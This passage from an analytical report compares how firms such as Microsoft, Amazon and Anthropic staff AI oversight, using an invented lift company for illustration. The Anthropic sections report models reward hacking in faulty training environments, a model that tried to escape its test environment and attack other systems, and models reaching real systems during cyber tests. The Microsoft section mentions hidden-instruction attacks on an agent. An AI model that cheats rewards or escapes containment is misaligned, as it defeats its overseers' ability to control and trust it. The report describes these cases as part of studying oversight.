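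When existing staff take on this work and it fails, the reason is typically that they lack the skill. Testers add a line about AI to their checklist, ask each question once and record a pass. Because the paperwork is complete, nobody notices that the tests could not have found the fault. Time is also a problem. If each of the seven testers spends one day a week on the assistant, the firm has the equivalent of 1.4 full-time posts, but none of the seven may practise enough to become good at it. SR 26-2 makes the general point that useful criticism of a model depends on technical knowledge, which an independent department can lack.

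The firm could instead hire a separate team of three specialists to evaluate every AI system and report to the chief executive. They would gain expertise quickly, compare problems across products and have no part in building what they judge. This option is closest to the traditional bank arrangement, and it makes most sense where an error could have very serious consequences or where customers need evidence from someone outside the product team.

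A separate team of specialists can easily delay releases. Three people have 15 working days between them each week. If the firm's six product teams each release once a week and every review takes two days, reviews fill 12 of those days. Two more releases a week would raise the total to 16, which is more than the team has even when nobody is on holiday. Product teams will then press for shorter reviews or stop telling the specialists about small changes. The specialists may also know a lot about language models but little about lifts, so they could accept a plausible answer that any technician would recognise as dangerous.

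A separate team may also lack the power to change anything. American Banker's article argues that Enron's risk committee, Arthur Andersen's quality controls and WorldCom's internal audit existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone. WorldCom is a poor example, because its internal auditors uncovered the company's accounting fraud in 2002. They pursued questions that senior managers had discouraged, which suggests that the willingness and standing to persist matter at least as much as a place on the organisation chart.

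The firm could put an evaluation specialist in each product team that works on the assistant, while the quality manager writes one rule for all the teams. The rule might specify the minimum number of test questions, who may change an expected answer, and when the firm must call in an outside assessor. Specialists in the teams learn the product, and by attending design meetings they can object to a design before anyone builds it, when it is easiest to change. The common rule lets the quality manager compare results across teams.

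This arrangement typically fails when the specialists gradually take on their teams' priorities. A specialist whose manager has promised a release for Friday may decide that a borderline result is acceptable. Teams can also interpret the rule differently. If one counts a missing warning as a failure and another treats it as a matter of style, their pass rates aren't comparable. At the stricter levels of ISO 26262, someone who shares an immediate superior with the developers could not assess their work. The firm can reduce the problem by having the quality manager decide the specialists' pay and having the specialists assess each other's products before release.

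With 60 engineers, the firm would probably be better off absorbing most of the work and hiring one evaluation engineer into the test team to train the others and design the harder tests. It would need an outside assessor for the few changes that could injure someone, because the evaluation engineer cannot independently check tests she designed. A company with 6,000 engineers and many AI products could keep a separate team busy and also place specialists in other teams. The small firm would have a stronger case for separate staff if its assistant began to act for technicians, for example by restarting lifts. The hazard analysis would then cover the machine's movements as well as the advice, and two safety engineers who had worked on the design could not also assess it.

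## What happened in organisations that created these roles?

Several real organisations have made choices like the ones the invented firm faces. Box created new job categories. Mastercard, TELUS and Boston Consulting Group built on existing departments, Microsoft and Amazon added reviews, and Anthropic moved engineers off product work. Most of the public accounts of these choices come from the companies themselves.

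### New job categories at Box

Box, which sells software for managing companies' documents, is the best example of AI leading to new job titles. *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, told the New York Times that AI had created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier. PYMNTS names four of them: AI architect, AI solutions manager, model evaluator and AI business automation engineer.

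Of these, only the model evaluator clearly checks AI. Levie said Box needs more people because it sells AI to its customers and because faster work inside the company creates new bottlenecks. Neither reason is oversight. PYMNTS argues that firms need model evaluators because models are not interchangeable and somebody has to choose between them. A purchasing engineer at the lift company does a similar job when she tests brake linings from three suppliers, although a model, unlike a lining, can change after the firm has chosen it.

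Thirteen categories could cover 13 people or several hundred. It is also unclear whom Box's model evaluators report to, and whether the company hired them from outside or retrained its testers. Levie sells AI, so he benefits when people see it as a source of jobs.

### Programmes that grew out of privacy and data teams

The companies in the IAPP's 2025 report mostly started with the staff they had. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams worked together to prepare for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and saw early on that the company would need rules for AI. In 2022, after almost five years of cooperation, Mastercard combined the two teams in one AI governance programme. The core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. It screens AI projects from every department, concentrates on those that use personal information or could harm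 people or the company's reputation, and sends potentially high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders. When it lacks the knowledge to answer a question about a project, such as one about copyright, it borrows a specialist from another department. It has also hired or trained people for skills that nobody in the company had.

TELUS, a Canadian communications company, acted when generative AI tools became available to the public. Its Data & Trust Office wrote policies and training based on the company's existing principles, and worked with technology staff to put approved models on a platform that TELUS controls. Three groups of employees help to apply the rules:

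- Executives appoint data stewards in each part of the business, who help colleagues complete impact assessments.
- Any employee can join the Purple Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses and suggests how to fix them.
- The Responsible AI Squad, which began as an informal gathering of engineers, policy staff and risk staff, meets monthly to review new uses of AI.

Most of these people presumably oversee AI alongside their ordinary jobs, so TELUS could have dozens of employees doing this work without advertising a post for it.

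Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wanted to manage the risks of the AI it uses and the AI it delivers to clients. It compared commercial tools, found none that met its needs, and built its own. The tool lists every internal and client project. Consultants get a first assessment of the risks before a project starts and a full one if it goes ahead. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law record the safeguards the project must have. The executive responsible for a project can see its risks at any time, and so would find it hard to claim later not to have known about them. A chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the process. The officer's title is new, but most of the people who assess the risks belong to existing departments.

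None of the three case studies describes a project that the company stopped. The IAPP writes that Mastercard's core team and council advise other departments, and that BCG's council provides "review and guidance". TELUS comes closer to a veto, because its open testing is meant to assure staff that the company won't release a tool until testers have shown it to be safe. The only outside check on any of the results is a privacy by design certificate for TELUS's customer support tool, which the IAPP says was the first generative AI system in the world to receive one. The certificate concerns how the tool handles personal data and doesn't show whether its answers are right.

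The IAPP's survey also suggests that firms were slow to recruit. Of the organisations working on AI governance, 10 per cent were recruiting a governance specialist, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The IAPP suggests that firms may be drawing these staff from related disciplines. It also claims that building a team gradually, and then giving senior managers authority over it, leads to fewer problems. A single survey cannot establish this, because companies with fewer problems may have had more money for senior managers.

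### Reviews before release at Microsoft

In 2018 Microsoft commissioned an assessment of how AI affects human rights, and in 2019 it wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules. It has since rewritten the rules to keep up with new laws and with products that combine several models and tools, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, and an Office of Responsible AI that reviews difficult cases. A council of corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business holds quarterly oversight meetings under Brad Smith, the president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. "Champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the rules, and the programme's leaders regularly brief a board committee. Microsoft has thus combined two of the invented firm's options,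 a central team and specialists who sit with the developers.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and rules determine which requirements apply to it. This lets people without expertise in AI risk start the process, but a wrong answer could mean that a risky product faces too few requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

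Microsoft applies a stricter "Sensitive Use" review when an AI system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 of these cases in the same year and more than 1,900 since 2019, so the earlier years averaged fewer than 250. Over 30 per cent of the latest cases concerned agents or similar autonomous features.

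Some examples show what a review can change. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act for its user. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, helped identify the main risks, including that somebody could hide instructions to the agent in a web page or message. The developers made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. They also limited it to the files and functions its user can access. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

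The developers of an image generator found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. They tightened the safety filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. A quality inspector makes the same choice when she sets a limit that scraps a few good circuit boards to keep bad ones from reaching customers.

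Security staff do much of the remaining work under their existing titles. Microsoft expanded its established process for developing secure software to include methods for analysing threats to AI agents. Its existing security response centre investigates reports of AI problems. The centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Code that Microsoft's engineers write with its own AI assistant goes through the usual pull request reviews and automated tests, and high-risk changes may be reviewed more closely.

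Microsoft's rules clearly block a project only if it falls in a "restricted" category. For a sensitive use, the reviewers decide whether the project needs further safeguards. Microsoft reports how many cases it reviewed but not how many launches the reviewers refused or delayed, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers usually approve projects.

Microsoft's published results from its own use of AI mostly concern speed. For instance, its human resources staff handled 20 per cent more cases with AI that drafts replies. Advisers have to check each reply before it goes out, and a count of how often they corrected the drafts would be better evidence about oversight.

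### Sign-off rules at Amazon

Amazon's case is the most disputed. The Financial Times linked a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to an AI agent. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Amazon blamed an engineer's account that had broader permissions than expected. Amazon played down the outage but introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening, and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

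In March 2026, faults on Amazon's shopping site prevented customers from paying or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, reportedly wrote in an email that a weekly meeting would introduce new safeguards for engineers' use of AI. Under one of them, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026).

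Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the meeting's briefing note, a reference to AI had been removed before the meeting. Amazon says the Financial Times has since corrected some of its claims. The evidence suggests managers considered a senior sign-off rule, but it does not show that Amazon adopted one.

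Amazon did tighten its rules for important code, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. For 90 days, engineers working on 335 systems that directly affect shoppers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. As described, the rule covers all changes to those systems, so it doesn't contradict Amazon's denial. It is also easier to enforce than a rule about AI, because a manager can check whether a system is on a list but may not know how much of a change an AI tool wrote.

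Two reviews should catch more faults than one. If each reviewer catches 60 per cent of them and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together will catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

or 84 per cent. The gain will be smaller if the second reviewer relies on the first, or if both read the same AI-written summary. The second review also takes as much time as the first. At the lift company, where one reviewer already spends 20 hours a week on 40 changes, the same rule would require another 20 hours from somebody else.

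Neither the reported sign-off rule nor the second review would necessarily have prevented the AI-related incident. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company describes the underlying cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. It could measure the effect of the 90-day rule by comparing outages before and after, but NDTV's report dates from the start of the period, too early to include the results.

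### Engineers moved to security at Anthropic

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company thought its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers and its old access controls could not cope with the number of agents its staff used. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

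By Anthropic's own dates, its temporary reassignment of engineers began almost four months before the company disclosed the incidents in July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment as new in its coverage of the company's 31 August announcement, which made it look like a response to those incidents. Anthropic mentions no new job titles for the engineers. The security team's goal took priority over other work where necessary, which gave the team more authority than most trust officers have.

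Anthropic also stopped work to improve quality control in training. During reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in simulated environments and receives a reward for success. If an environment is faulty, the model can earn the reward by cheating and may learn to cheat elsewhere. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training after noticing signs of this. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its staff could check them, much as developers with coding agents produce more code than reviewers can check.

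In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, and the employees responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Repaired environments needed a new certification before anyone could use them again. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Quality managers in factories use much the same method when they stop a production line, set suspect parts aside and inspect them again.

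Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer than necessary. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

One experiment gives some evidence that such checks matter, because it supports the claim that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, this model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. However, training on environments chosen for their faults is an extreme case, and the experiment did not measure how many faults Anthropic's reviewers catch.

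### The duty nobody clearly owned

The spring effort left a gap, and Anthropic acknowledges that its security work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". During cybersecurity tests in an outside organisation's environment, Anthropic's models reached real computer systems because somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Neither Anthropic nor its partner seems to have been clearly responsible for checking that the environment was sealed and watching the tests as they ran. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated checks on a sample of records afterwards.

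The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that it had received no warning of such severe misbehaviour from its pre-release audits.

When a lift manufacturer sends a brake to an outside laboratory, its quality staff normally check the laboratory's methods before relying on its results. Anthropic now likewise asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept conditions on how the tests are run. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must confirm this before each evaluation. Before the tests begin, the model should try to escape the environment under close human supervision.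 The tester should also check that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a way around the rules. The written instructions must define what the model may touch. During the test, an automated monitor should end any run that goes beyond those limits and alert a person.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests until these conditions were in place. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. The company does not name the person who made these decisions. The new rules make the duties much clearer, but Anthropic does not report creating a new post.

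### Outside evaluators inside AI developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI developer but belong to an outside organisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

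Until now, outside reviewers have often arrived after something went wrong. METR reviewed OpenAI's July incident, and Anthropic planned to have its own incidents reviewed by METR, according to ITPro. An embedded evaluator could ask, before a test starts, who will be watching it. The pledges alone don't settle which models and records she can see, whether she can publish findings without the company's permission, or whether she can delay a test or a release, and how useful she is will depend on all three.

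American bank regulators have stationed examiners in the largest banks for decades. The examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, but an evaluator whose position depends on a company's promise can lose her access if the company changes its mind. She may also come to share the priorities of the people she works beside, as the invented firm's specialists might.

### Who did the work, and who could stop it

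The table compares the cases.

| Organisation | What prompted the change | Who does the work | Who directs or oversees it | Power to stop work | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Selling AI and using it | People in new job categories | Unclear | Unclear | Number of job categories |
| Mastercard | Privacy law and early plans for AI | Merged teams, with some new skills | Council of senior leaders | Gives advice | None |
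| TELUS | Public release of generative AI | Existing staff with extra duties | Data & Trust Office | Implied for tools that fail testing | A privacy certificate |
| BCG | Risks in AI for clients and its own use | Existing specialists and a chief AI ethics officer | The officer and an executive council | Gives review and guidance | None |
| Microsoft | AI principles, new laws and new products | A central office and staff in product groups | Executive council and a board committee | "Restricted" uses cannot proceed | Number of reviews |
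| Amazon | Outages | Existing engineers | Operations managers | Important changes wait for two reviews, reportedly | None |
| Anthropic | Greater exposure to attack and faults in training | Existing engineers and researchers, some temporarily | Security team and the teams that check training | Freezes and pauses | Share of environments with problems |

Apart from Box, these organisations relied heavily on people they already employed. The cases support the view that existing professions will absorb the work, but the sample is skewed towards large companies with strong privacy and security departments to build on. A start-up might have to hire. Reassigning people also takes them away from other work, which job counts don't show. Anthropic's product teams, for example, gave up most new features for part of the year.

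In these accounts, the power to stop work usually comes from a rule or from the company's leadership. Amazon holds a change until its review is finished, and Anthropic does not use uncertified environments in training. None of the cases includes an AI ethicist or trust officer who stopped a launch that product managers wanted. This may happen privately, because a company has little reason to publicise a product that was nearly unsafe.

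### Few measured results

The companies chose what to disclose, and Credo AI, the IAPP's partner in its case studies, has an interest in showing that governance works. Amazon is the only case here in which journalists' reports from inside the company contradicted its account, and the two sides still disagree. The firm that He and colleagues studied kept much better records, but only of code review.

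Most published figures count activity. If the lift company's trust officer reviewed 30 releases last year and 60 this year, customers could not tell from those figures whether the lifts had become safer. To show that, she would need the fault rate before and after she took the job, and ideally a comparison with products she did not review. Companies that change their rules for everybody at once lose that comparison. Microsoft could have introduced its new standard in one product group at a time, in random order, and compared the groups that had it with those still waiting.

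Serious failures are also too rare for a few months of data to show whether a new check works. Suppose a firm has four major outages in one quarter, introduces a second review, and has two in the next. If the average were still four a quarter, and outages occurred independently, the firm would have two or fewer in about 24 per cent of quarters. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the second review worked.

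Some employers are looking for better measures. According to Gibson, the retailer Canadian Tire advertised for a director to measure how well its engineers work with AI and how effective its automation is. Such a director would learn more from frequent small events than from outages. The director could count the faulty changes that reviewers caught, those that customers found first, and the deliberately planted faults that nobody noticed.
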